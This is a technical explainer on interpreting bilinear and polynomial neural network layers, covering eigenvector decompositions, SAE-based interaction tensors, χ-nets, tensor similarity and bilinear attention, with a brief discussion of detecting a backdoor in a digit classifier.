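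An eigenvector can still be misleading by itself. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues found that the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responded to horizontal lines across the middle of the image, and probably cancelled the positive eigenvector's contribution on those 4s. Similarly, in the two-dimensional example, neither eigenvector computed the conjunction alone.

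The eigenvectors were fairly consistent between training runs. The top ones had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, which was generally higher for larger layers. Models of different sizes matched less closely. In the workshop paper, the top eigenvectors of a 30-dimensional model had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.6 with their closest matches in a 300-dimensional one. Some similarity is expected because digits occupy the same central pixels. Comparing eigenvectors for different digits would show how much of the similarity is specific to the class.

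Classifying digits required few eigenvectors. In the workshop paper, keeping ten for each digit reduced accuracy by less than one percent. Pearce and colleagues later reported a drop of only 0.01% with a handful per digit. This is good evidence that the layer's computation is effectively low-rank on this task, but a small set of directions could classify digits well even if some of them had no clear meaning.

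### The effect of noise in training

The readability of the eigenvectors depended heavily on how Pearce and colleagues trained the network. Without regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting accidents of its training data, the eigenvectors put large weights on scattered pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of these weights and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Accuracy rose from 97.6% without noise to 98.1% with a moderate amount, then fell to 97.2% at the highest level, where the noise was about three times as large as the digit. Looking at the eigenvectors could therefore reveal overfitting that would be hard to infer from a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy.

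The paper is inconsistent about how noise affects the number of important eigenvectors. According to the main text, the spectrum has lower rank with more noise, but in the appendix measurements noise increased the number of important eigenvectors, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced it. The appendix is probably more reliable because it varies noise and weight decay separately. Dropout, another common form of regularisation, made no visible difference. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels split features into several eigenvectors that detected the same pattern in different places.

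Several sets of weights can classify digits about equally well, and the ones people find easiest to read come from training with noise. A clear picture of one layer's weights is therefore limited evidence about bilinear layers in general.

### A labelling rule recovered from weights

A better test is whether the eigenvectors can reveal a rule hidden in a network. Pearce and colleagues took their task from Stephen Casper's 2023 interpretability challenge. A network had learned to label digit images as true or false, and contestants had to work out the rule. The label was true if the image closely resembled one specific picture of a 1, or the same picture with light and dark reversed. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had already solved the challenge with several methods, using the original dataset and a hint.

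Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its scores for true and false. One eigenvalue was 0.19, and no other exceeded 0.04 in magnitude. The corresponding eigenvector was positive over the target 1 and negative around it. The target gives a large positive dot product with this eigenvector and the reversed picture gives a large negative one, and squaring makes both positive. The decomposition recovered the rule without using any images. The network also needed biases to compare the similarity with a threshold.

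This is an impressive result, but the task suits the method unusually well. The rule is close to the square of a single dot product, which is what one eigenvector computes. The network in the original challenge isn't bilinear, so the method can't be applied to it. The experiment therefore shows that eigenvectors can reveal a rule of this form in a network built for the analysis.

### Adversarial images

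The eigenvectors also predict how to fool the network. Pearce and colleagues constructed masks, fixed patterns that they added to every image to make the network see a chosen digit. Adding an eigenvector itself would be imprecise, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap and the mask would activate several at once. They instead put the top ten positive eigenvectors into a matrix and took its pseudoinverse. Each resulting mask mᵢ satisfies

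vᵢ · mᵢ = 1 and vⱼ · mᵢ = 0 for the other nine

This is the same calculation as unbinding one role in a TPR.

Masks for the digit 3 reduced accuracy much more than masks with the same pixels in random order, and the network often mistook the altered images for a 3. The masks worked even on a network trained with noise. For a network trained without noise, Pearce and colleagues confined the mask to pixels near the border that were active in fewer than 1% of the images, and it still had more effect than a random mask. They made the masks without any training or runs of the network. The experiment provides causal evidence for the eigenvectors, including the ones that looked like overfitting.

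### Quadratic approximations of ordinary layers

A ReLU layer has no exact interaction matrix, but a quadratic function can approximate the layer. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) fit the quadratic with the smallest average squared error. They treat every product xᵢxⱼ as an additional input, so the problem becomes ordinary linear regression. If the inputs are Gaussian, formulas give the averages needed for the regression directly from the network's weights. The same approach works for gated layers. Each output of the fitted quadratic has an interaction matrix whose eigenvectors can be examined as before.

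Belrose and Rigg found that the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. They measured this on artificial inputs that imitate the digits' statistics. The exact solution for those inputs required too much computation, so they started from the solution for simpler Gaussian inputs and adjusted it by training. Their strongest causal test used only the linear approximation. Removing its four most important directions from the images reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten left it close to guessing, although people could still read the digits. The test shows that the linear terms matter to the original network, but it doesn't test the products of inputs.

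### What the eigenvectors leave open

Eigenvectors are orthogonal because the mathematics requires it, and features need not be. Suppose an output adds up the squared matches to two overlapping templates, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8):

x₁² + (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)²

The eigenvectors point along (2, 1) and (1, −2), the sum and difference of the templates, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. Neither template is an eigenvector. *Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages* raises the same objection for visual neurons, whose features probably overlap. It replaces the eigenvectors with combinations of edge detectors, which don't have to be orthogonal, but this requires knowing what kind of feature to expect.

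There is an argument that orthogonal components are natural units of learning. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, consider an interaction matrix that training moves gradually towards a target matrix. If the matrix starts small and lines up with the target's singular vectors, the strength cᵢ of each component approaches its target value sᵢ independently of the others:

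dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ measure how strongly the two weight matrices already represent component i. In this setting, removing one component would leave the others intact. However, the alignment is an assumption, and the components learned independently are the target's orthogonal components. If a task combines overlapping features, the argument doesn't show that training separates them.

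A single eigenvector can mix several features. Its positive and negative regions can respond to different things because squaring removes the sign. In the workshop paper, one eigenvector for the digit 1 combined 1s with different slants. Pearce and colleagues expect more mixing when inputs are sparse. If each image contained a small digit in only one quarter of the frame, an eigenvector could hold an unrelated pattern for each quarter without interference.

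Each output direction also has its own eigenvectors. The digit network has ten sets of 512, which are orthogonal within a set but overlap between sets. Adding two outputs can produce eigenvectors that neither output has. For example, x₁² − x₂² has eigenvectors along the two axes and 2x₁x₂ has them along the diagonals, but their sum has them at 22.5° to the axes. An eigenvector therefore describes how one output depends on the input, and the layer has no single list of features for all its outputs.

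Eigenvectors can obscure which features the layer multiplies together. The output x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ has two equal positive eigenvalues, so any rotation of their two eigenvectors is just as valid. One choice gives x₁ + x₂ and x₃ + x₄, which keep the pairs separate, while another gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ and x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, which each involve all four features. The entries of Q show the pairs unambiguously, because they link x₁ only to x₂ and x₃ only to x₄. For a trained network, however, reading the pairs from Q requires a list of input features to serve as its rows and columns.

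## Reading feature interactions from language-model weights

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can supply that list. Pearce and colleagues trained one SAE on the input of a bilinear layer and another on its output, then rewrote the layer's weights to show how strongly each pair of input features drives each output feature.

### The tensor in terms of dictionary features

The input SAE approximates the hidden state as x ≈ Σ_b z_b d_b, where z_b is the activation of latent b and d_b is its dictionary vector. For an output latent a, let u be its encoder direction, and let Q_a be the layer's interaction matrix for that direction. The latent's value before the ReLU is then xᵀQ_a x, and substituting the sum for x gives

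xᵀQ_a x ≈ Σ_bc t_abc z_b z_c, where t_abc = d_bᵀQ_a d_c

The entry t_abc measures how much input features b and c together drive output feature a. Since Q_a is symmetric, t_abc equals t_acb, so two different features b and c contribute 2t_abc z_b z_c in total. t_abb is feature b's interaction with itself.

In the smallest language model in the study, which has a 512-dimensional hidden state and 2,048 latents in each dictionary, the full tensor has 8.6 billion entries. Each output latent has 2.1 million different pairs of inputs, but the SAEs allow only 30 active latents at a time, so at most 465 of those pairs contribute on any given token. The weights give the size of each interaction, but a large entry matters only if its two input features occur together, and measuring how often they do requires data.

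Small entries are hard to interpret. With 2,048 vectors in 512 dimensions, many dictionary vectors must overlap, so an interaction involving one feature also produces weaker entries for features that resemble it.

The SAEs introduce error even though the layer's arithmetic is exact. If x̂ is the part of the hidden state that the input SAE captures and ε is the part it misses, the tensor leaves out 2x̂ᵀQ_aε + εᵀQ_aε. The output SAE also keeps only its 30 largest latents, so whether latent a is active depends partly on how large the others are.

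### Tokens as features

In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues read interactions from a one-layer model without an SAE by using tokens as the features. The current token's vector enters the bilinear layer directly. An earlier token's vector arrives through an attention head, which multiplies it by a fixed matrix. An entry of the tensor describes a pattern such as "said", followed later by a comma, followed by a quotation mark.

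For one head, 99 of the 100 largest entries for predicting a quotation mark paired an earlier verb of speech, such as "say" or "shout", with a comma or colon at the current position. Another head paired an earlier quotation mark with punctuation at the current position, where a quotation usually closes.

These entries depend on order because the head's matrix maps the earlier token to different directions from the current token's. For example, "said" followed by a comma has a different entry from a comma followed by "said". This is the additive matrix binding that Wattenberg and Viégas described, with "earlier token" and "current token" as the roles. Attention creates these roles before the bilinear layer, which only multiplies its inputs.

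### A circuit for negation

The later study used three deeper models with bilinear layers. One has six layers and 33 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. The other two were trained on web text; one has 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 335 million.

In layer 4 of the children's-story model, two output latents activate on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One makes positive next words such as "good" and "safe" more likely, and the other favors negative words such as "bad" and "sad". Their dictionary vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975. Pearce and colleagues call the first latent "not-good", presumably because it makes the phrase "not good" more likely.

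The largest interactions for "not-good" link two groups of input latents. One group represents negation, and the other makes negative words more likely. Latents in either group have almost no interaction with themselves, so neither group alone is enough to activate the feature. The interactions of a latent for positive sentiment have the opposite sign. The word "not" therefore shifts the prediction towards "good" if a story has been leading towards "bad".

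The interaction matrix for "not-good" has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Any two terms with opposite signs can be factored into a product:

λ(v₁ · x)² − μ(v₂ · x)² = (p · x)(q · x)

where p = √λ v₁ + √μ v₂ and q = √λ v₁ − √μ v₂. With these eigenvalues, p and q have a cosine similarity of −0.03. The two eigenvectors therefore amount to a product of two almost perpendicular directions, apparently one for negation and one that runs from positive to negative sentiment.

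This product correlated at 0.66 with the latent's actual activation, or 0.76 counting only tokens on which the latent was active. It thus accounts for a little over half of the variation in activation on those tokens. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the circuit, so it doesn't show how common such circuits are. They also don't report testing whether removing the interaction changes the model's next word.

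### Conjunction or binding?

The negation circuit is best described as a signed conjunction of "there is a negation here" and "the expected word is negative". The product doesn't encode whose mood the sentence is about. The circuit resembles one term of a tensor product representation, with sentiment as the filler and "negated" as the role, but it doesn't have to solve the binding problem because there is no second role to confuse with the first.

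A test with swapped bindings would need something like these two texts:

- "Tom was sad and Lily was happy. Now Tom was not"
- "Tom was happy and Lily was sad. Now Tom was not"

The first text should continue with "sad" and the second with "happy". Suppose the input SAE has separate latents for Tom, Lily, sad and happy, and each latent has the same activation at the final "not" in both texts. The products of these activations are then also the same, so the tensor gives the same result for both texts. If the SAE's latents don't encode which character has which mood, the tensor can't recover it.

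The layer itself might still respond differently to the two texts, because their hidden states could differ in the part ε that the SAE misses. Comparing xᵀQ_a x with the tensor's sum would reveal this. The eigenvectors of Q_a are less prone to this problem because they apply to the whole hidden state and need only an output direction.

The model might also avoid the problem by using attention to do the binding. If attention copies only Tom's mood to the final token, multiplying that mood by the negation gives the right answer.

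### How many directions an output feature needs

The negation circuit needed two eigenvectors. To see whether other output latents are as simple, Pearce and colleagues examined a layer about two-thirds of the way through each of the three models. They approximated each latent's activation using only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, then compared the approximation with the real activation. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most latents exceeded 0.75 with two.

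These correlations are weak evidence of conjunctions because they include only tokens on which the latent was active. In the decomposition of x₁x₂, for example, the sum direction alone tends to rise and fall with the product when both features are present. When only one is present, the sum is still nonzero although the product is zero, but the correlations mostly exclude those tokens. A latent that one eigenvector predicts well could also be a single input feature passing through the layer without any interaction.

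The result also depends on how long the SAE has trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five larger SAEs on the same layer of the 16-layer model, each for twice as long as the one before:

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average correlation, two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

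The layer's weights did not change, so how simple its computation appears depends partly on the dictionary. The correlation more than tripled while the usual measure of SAE quality barely changed, so an SAE that looks finished by that measure may still be a poor basis for reading interactions.

### Polynomial fits to ordinary layers

For ordinary layers, Belrose and Rigg's quadratic fit gives an approximate interaction matrix. Their formulas assume Gaussian inputs, so the weighted sum y that enters each hidden unit is also Gaussian, and Stein's lemma reduces the fit to averages over y alone. The slope of the linear part is the average derivative of the nonlinear function, which for a ReLU is the share of inputs on which the unit is active.

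If y has mean 0 and variance 1, for example, the best quadratic is

ReLU(y) ≈ 0.2 + 0.5y + 0.2y²

GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, also has exact formulas, but other functions need numerical integration. In a gated layer, the averages are over the two Gaussian sums that enter each unit.

How far a quadratic suffices depends heavily on how often a unit is on. The same calculation for a single ReLU, with y of variance 1, gives these shares of explained variance:

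| Mean of y | Unit is on | Best linear fit | Best quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of the time | 73% | 97% |
| −1 | 16% of the time | 37% | 80% |
| −2 | 2% of the time | 9% | 35% |

Belrose and Rigg's figure of over 95% for a digit classifier is therefore plausible for units that are often on, but units that respond only to rare inputs would fit much worse. Gated layers are similarly hard to fit with a single quadratic. As *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) points out, a gated layer with ReLU gates is piecewise quadratic. It is exactly a bilinear layer while the same gates stay open, but one quadratic for all inputs has to average over many such pieces.

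Size is another obstacle. For 784 pixels there are 307,720 products of two inputs, and the exact fit requires a table of their covariances with about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg consider degree two the highest feasible for large networks. They say that if the quadratic fits a layer badly, the method by itself can do little to interpret it.

### Polynomials in pretrained language models

Results from Whipp's *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) suggest that a simple quadratic often fits badly. Whipp fitted the best linear map to each of the 36 MLPs in three small language models (GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m), with R² values from about 0.2 to 0.996. Adding a trained quadratic term typically raised R² by less than 0.01, and by 0.13 at most. In two layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, the linear fit explained only 4–7% of the variance and the quadratic term added almost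 nothing.

However, Whipp's quadratic term had only rank 16. Judging by its parameter count, this means that all the outputs shared 16 products, whereas a general quadratic in 768 dimensions has 295,296. The experiment rules out a few dominant products, but not a large number of modest ones.

R² can also understate how much the products affect the model's predictions. In the first layer of llama-160m, the linear fit had an R² of 0.96, but replacing the MLP with it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 76 points from about 41. Adding the quadratic term improved R² by only 0.002 but reduced the perplexity increase to 43 points.

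Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, tried more general polynomials on GPT-2 small. After subtracting the best linear fit, Balogh kept the 10% of tokens with the largest residuals, reduced the inputs to 50 dimensions and fitted polynomials of degree two to seven. The best R² was 0.06 in layer 9 and 0.26 in layer 11. Overfitting may explain the poor fits at higher degrees, since a general cubic in 50 variables has over 23,000 coefficients and the fit used about 7,000 tokens. But the results were similar with as few as 10 dimensions.

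Balogh's explanation is that the neurons act as switches. One neuron in layer 11 was on for 11% of all tokens but 81% of the most nonlinear ones. This is consistent with the ReLU calculation, where a quadratic is the worst fit for units that are seldom on.

Some layers may contain little feature interaction. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) reports that replacing any one of the MLPs in layers 7 to 15 of Pythia-2.8B with a linear map raised perplexity by less than 4%, while replacing the first MLP raised it by 513%. Researchers looking for products of features would do better to start with layers where a linear replacement raises perplexity sharply.

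Polynomials can work in larger models if they replace each nonlinear function separately. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes doing this so that the model can run on encrypted data. Perplexity rose only from 12.67 to 12.79 on a small sample of about 1,000 tokens. Approximating each function accurately is much easier than describing a whole layer with one quadratic, but it provides no interaction matrices.

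### Converting a pretrained model

The alternative is to change the model so that its layers become bilinear. TinyLlama's gates use the function Swish(y) = y · sigmoid(βy) with β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the gate becomes linear and the layer bilinear. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues compared setting β to 0 immediately with lowering it gradually during further training on about 105 million tokens. Both methods reached the same loss.

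| Version of TinyLlama-1.1B | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.559 |
| Bilinear, 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear, 500 million tokens | 2.354 |
| Original gates, 105 million tokens of the same text | 2.294 |

The last row is the fair comparison, because the original model was trained on a different mixture of text. The remaining gap of 0.06 corresponds to about 6% higher perplexity. The bilinear version was still improving at 500 million tokens, far fewer than the 3 trillion used to train the original. A second attempt, in the later paper, left a gap of about 0.05 after 400 million tokens.

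Conversion thus takes little compute, at least at this size, and TinyLlama still seems to be the largest model converted this way. The converted model may work differently even if its loss is similar. Pearce and colleagues warn that the extra training may change its knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and they recommend using the bilinear version as well as studying it. Neither paper reports feature interactions from the converted model, so it remains untested whether a circuit like the one for negation would survive conversion.

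## Networks built entirely from multiplicative layers

SAEs let researchers study one bilinear layer at a time, but they only approximate the hidden states on either side of it. If every layer of a network is multiplicative, the layers can be composed directly, without SAEs between them. The whole network is then one polynomial, and its weights determine every coefficient.

### The degree doubles with each layer

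Suppose a first bilinear layer computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, and a second multiplies the results. The output, x₁x₂x₃x₄, depends on all four inputs together. A third layer can multiply two such outputs, and in general L layers give a polynomial of degree 2ᴸ.

The polynomial soon becomes too large to write out. Three layers acting on 256-dimensional vectors, with a 1 appended for biases, compute a polynomial of degree 8. Each output then has about 2 × 10¹⁹ coefficients, one for every ordered choice of eight inputs, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ after merging products that differ only in order. The layers themselves, with two matrices each, have fewer than 400,000 parameters in total.

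The appended 1 matters more in a deep network than in a single layer. Without it, three layers could produce only terms of degree 8, but real tasks often depend on terms of much lower degree. With it, a layer can multiply a feature by 1 to pass it on unchanged.

### Tensor diagrams and formats

A tensor network describes such a polynomial exactly without listing its coefficients. Researchers usually draw it as a diagram in which each tensor is a box and each of its indices is a wire. A vector has one wire and a matrix has two. Joining two wires means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, so two matrices joined by a wire represent their matrix product. Unjoined wires are the inputs and outputs.

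In the diagram of a bilinear layer, three matrices meet at a dot, which stands for elementwise multiplication. Two of the matrices receive copies of the input, and the third leads to the output. When layers are stacked, each copy of a hidden state requires its own copy of the layers and inputs below it. Three layers therefore unfold into a tree with eight copies of the input at the bottom, and all copies of a given layer share the same weights.

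The tree is one of several standard ways to store a large tensor in small pieces:

- The canonical polyadic (CP) format is a sum of outer products, with one vector per index in each term. A bilinear layer is already in this format, with one term per hidden unit.
- The Tucker format compresses each index to r dimensions with a matrix, then uses a small core tensor with an entry for every combination of the compressed indices.
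- The tree format also compresses each index to r dimensions, but then combines the results two at a time.

The table counts the numbers needed for one output that depends on ten inputs, with r = 3 and three CP terms:

| Format | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full tensor | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| CP | 120 | 240 |
| Tucker | 201 | 6,801 |
| Tree | 183 | 411 |
| Tree, same weights across each level | 66 | 93 |

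The Tucker core still grows exponentially with the degree. CP may need many more than three terms, although it appears to use the fewest parameters among the formats without shared weights. For a rank-3 matrix A, the fourth-order tensor A ⊗ A fits in the tree with r = 3 but needs 9 CP terms, and A ⊗ A ⊗ A ⊗ A needs 81.

Such formats have a long history in machine learning. *Tensor Decompositions in Deep Learning* (Bacciu and Mandic, 2020) surveys their use for analysing multi-way data and compressing network parameters. Using them to interpret a network is more recent.

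### Ordering hidden directions by their effect on the whole network

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) call their stacked bilinear network a χ-net, short for "Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable network". They wanted a counterpart of the SVD for the whole network.

The coordinates of a hidden state are arbitrary, because one layer can multiply its output by an invertible matrix and the next can undo it, just as fillers and roles can be remixed without changing a TPR. Taking an SVD of each layer separately doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one layer writes to direction 1 with strength 10 and to direction 2 with strength 1, but the next layer reads only direction 2. The SVD of the first layer ranks direction 1 highest, although direction 1 has no effect on the output.

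Their algorithm, ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), takes the whole network into account. It starts from layers whose interaction matrices are symmetric.

1. Work upwards from the input. Flatten each layer into a wide matrix and factor it as RQ, where the rows of Q are orthogonal and have length 1. Keep Q as the new layer and multiply R into both inputs of the next one. At the end, only the output matrix is not orthogonal.
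2. Work downwards from the output. For each hidden state, compute a Gram matrix by multiplying the part of the network above it by its own transpose. The orthogonal layers below cancel out of this calculation.
3. Find the eigenvectors of each Gram matrix. Their eigenvalues measure how much of the whole tensor's squared norm passes through each direction.
4. Rewrite the layers in these directions and drop the weakest ones.

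Only the last step, truncation, changes the tensor. The tree for a three-layer χ-net has 15 internal wires. If truncating each wire removes at most ε²/15 of the squared norm, the truncated tensor differs from the original by at most a fraction ε of its norm. To keep the error within 10%, each truncation can remove at most about 0.07% of the squared norm.

This guarantee applies to the tensor, not to the network's accuracy, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work. The corresponding bound on the output grows with the eighth power of the input's length. The norm gives equal weight to every input direction, including those that rarely occur in the data.

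Running time grows linearly with the number of layers and with the fourth power of the hidden dimension h. Memory is usually the tighter limit, because each layer takes about h³ numbers to store. When h is 4,096, a common size for language models, that is about 69 billion numbers per layer.

### A three-layer network for house numbers

Dooms and colleagues applied ODT to a three-layer χ-net trained on SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. The network reached about 85% accuracy. Removing about 70% of its hidden dimensions had no effect on accuracy, and removing 90% caused only a small drop.

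They also computed an effective dimension for each hidden state, which gives little weight to weak directions. It ranged from 83 to 229 with a separate SVD of each layer and from 2 to 13 with ODT, so most of the structure could not be seen by analyzing any single layer alone.

Interactions with the appended 1 made up about 90% of the norm in the first two layers, so these layers mostly add features, and nearly all the multiplication happens in the third. Dooms and colleagues therefore traced the third layer's main eigenvectors back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear. The results looked like typical digits. In one example, a 3 that resembled a 9 strongly activated a feature for 9, but many smaller negative features reduced the score for 9 enough that the network classified the image as a 3.

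If the first two layers are nearly linear, the network is close to a single bilinear layer, and its accuracy fits that description:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ-net | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU network | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

In *Deep Interpretable Models*, a web summary of the work, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues say that single-layer models can't solve SVHN, but the table shows that one bilinear layer gets within two percentage points of three layers. A linear model reaches only 23%. SVHN is thus a mild test of a method for deep networks, since there was little deep interaction to find. The researchers also did not remove the remaining products from the first two layers to check whether accuracy survives without them.

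ODT's directions are orthogonal, so they mix overlapping features, as the eigenvectors of a single layer do. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to choose among decompositions that compute the same function. It scores each one by the length of a description of its parts and their wiring, plus the effort needed to explain each part to a person. A shorter decomposition is better only if it shortens the description by at least as much as it adds to the explanatory effort. In principle, this criterion could favour a factored code for colours and shapes over a long list of pairs. But the paper has no experiments, and its guarantee that compression helps assumes a length measure that already ranks decompositions by how easy they are to interpret.

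### Comparing whole networks

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use the same algebra to compare two networks. Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine similarity between the networks' full tensors. They avoid building these tensors by computing the inner product of every unit in one network with every unit in the other, one layer at a time. Each layer requires only the inner products from the layer below.

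For a single bilinear layer with symmetric interaction matrices, the similarity is 1 exactly when one network computes a positive multiple of the other's function. In deeper networks, a score of 1 still means that one function is a positive multiple of the other, but a low score doesn't mean that they differ. This is because Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately, since symmetrising across the branches of the tree would require the full tensor. Suppose two networks share a first layer that computes a = x₁², b = x₂² and c = x₁x₂, and one then outputs ab while the other outputs c². Both compute x₁²x₂², but their similarity under this procedure is 0. The norm in ODT has the same weakness, since ab − c² is always zero but its tensor is not.

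The most practical experiment used a single-layer SVHN network with a backdoor. Gonzalez and colleagues continued training it on images of which 10% had a small black diamond and the label 9. The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on clean images gave no sign of the change. They measured how sharply each kind of similarity separated the versions before and after the backdoor:

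| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected, without using any images, a change that didn't show up in tests on clean images. But it needs an earlier version of the network for comparison, and it doesn't identify the trigger.

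### Replacing attention

A transformer also has attention layers, and their usual form is not a polynomial. Softmax turns the dot products of token i's query with the key of each token j into positive weights that add up to 1. Bilinear attention leaves out softmax and multiplies two sets of dot products:

aᵢⱼ = (q₁ᵢ · k₁ⱼ)(q₂ᵢ · k₂ⱼ)

The output at token i is the sum over j of aᵢⱼvⱼ, where the value vⱼ is a linear function of token j's hidden state. Each term is a product of two queries, two keys and a value, so the output is a polynomial of degree 5 in the hidden states, and stacking two such layers gives degree 25. The attention weights aᵢⱼ can be negative and need not add up to 1, so a head can subtract a token's value instead of adding it.

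A product of two dot products is also a single dot product between outer products:

aᵢⱼ = (q₁ᵢ ⊗ q₂ᵢ) · (k₁ⱼ ⊗ k₂ⱼ)

This lets the network keep one running sum of vⱼ ⊗ k₁ⱼ ⊗ k₂ⱼ and multiply it by each new query, instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Computation then grows linearly with the length of the text rather than quadratically. With 128-dimensional queries and keys, this saves computation only beyond roughly 16,000 tokens, because each k₁ⱼ ⊗ k₂ⱼ has 128² entries. *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* (2026) notes that exact features of degree p need about dᵖ dimensions, so they are impractical in real models unless the vectors are compressed first.

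### Residual connections and normalisation

Transformers add each layer's output to its input, a residual connection. This fits the algebra, since copying x is the same as multiplying it by 1. With two bilinear layers f₁ and f₂, where f₂(y, z) is the symmetric bilinear form of the second layer, the output is

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x, x) + 2f₂(x, f₁(x)) + f₂(f₁(x), f₁(x))

The terms have degrees 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The fourth term multiplies original features by products from the first layer. The CompInterp tutorial, an unfinished online guide to χ-nets, recommends treating such a model as a sum of separate tensor networks, because combining the terms into one tensor obscures their structure.

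Normalisation is harder to accommodate. Doubling the input of three purely quadratic layers multiplies the output by 256, so training easily becomes unstable. The usual remedy is to divide each hidden state by its length, which is not a polynomial operation. This hardly matters for a single quadratic layer, because it rescales all the pairwise products by the same factor. But with biases or residual connections, terms of different degrees shrink by different amounts. In attention, each token has its own factor, which changes how much weight it gets relative to the others.

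Dooms and colleagues avoided the problem on SVHN by dividing by an average length, which they could merge into the weights after training. According to the tutorial, averages don't control inputs of unusual size. For a two-layer language model with bilinear attention and no MLPs, Gonzalez and colleagues used a single number per text, computed from the first token and applied just before the output. It scales every token's scores equally, so their ranking doesn't change.

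Keeping the whole network polynomial may be worth some effort. *Reading Why* (2026) describes a small text classifier that is a polynomial once the sums that normalise its attention weights are held fixed, so its score can be divided exactly among the words. Replacing only its bilinear layer with GELU barely changed accuracy, which went from 79% to 77%, but made the word scores less useful. The top-ranked word changed the answer in 27% of cases instead of 45%, and agreement with human annotators fell from 0.53 to 0.46. A version with softmax attention trained too badly for a fair comparison.

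### What the change costs in training

The most informative comparison for language models tested four versions of a model with about 500 million parameters, trained on web text. The versions combined bilinear or SwiGLU layers with bilinear or softmax attention, and were compared on how much training they needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Using bilinear instead of SwiGLU layers made almost no difference. The version with both bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches of data. One of the tensor similarity researchers ran the comparison, and Gonzalez and colleagues cite it as evidence that such models are competitive.

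The researcher's own estimate was much wider, from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax attention. There are several reasons for caution:

- Bilinear attention has twice as many query and key matrices, which gave those models about 10% more parameters.
- The comparison assumed equal time per training step, although softmax attention ran faster because it had specially optimised code.
- Models the size of GPT-2 small did much worse with the multiplicative layers. The researcher suspected training settings tuned for softmax at that size, but didn't test this.
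- The models normalised their queries and keys separately, so they weren't tensor networks throughout.

The last point means that 4% is the price of a nearly polynomial model, and removing the remaining normalisation might cost more.

No published result shows how much performance networks built entirely from multiplicative layers lose at the scale of current frontier models. The tutorial reports that modified transformers up to the size of GPT-2 generally match the loss of ordinary ones, but do worse when data are scarce and training repeats examples. Dooms and colleagues cite a 6% loss of sample efficiency for transformers with bilinear MLPs, and their own χ-nets were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks. Gonzalez and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with only 2.9 million parameters, and did not train a softmax version for comparison.

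Even if a multiplicative transformer is practical to use, it may still be hard to interpret. The researcher who ran the 500-million-parameter comparison later reported being unable to interpret even one the size of GPT-2 small.

### Binding in multiplicative networks

None of these experiments tested whether a decomposition recovers roles and fillers. The SVHN networks classify single digits. Gonzalez and colleagues tracked how well the two-layer language model predicted common short sequences of tokens. Tensor similarity showed distinct phases of training that other measures blurred, but they didn't work out what had changed between the phases.

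Their experiment on modular addition comes closer. A bilinear layer receives two numbers, a and b, and must compute the remainder of a + b after division by 113. Each number has its own bank of 113 inputs, so the input is a TPR with "first number" and "second number" as its roles. The network learned to handle pairs of numbers that were missing from its training data. But swapping the fillers never changes the sum, so the network doesn't need to keep the roles apart, though it would for subtraction. A random split of the sums also leaves almost every number in both positions in the training data, so it can't test unseen role–filler pairs.

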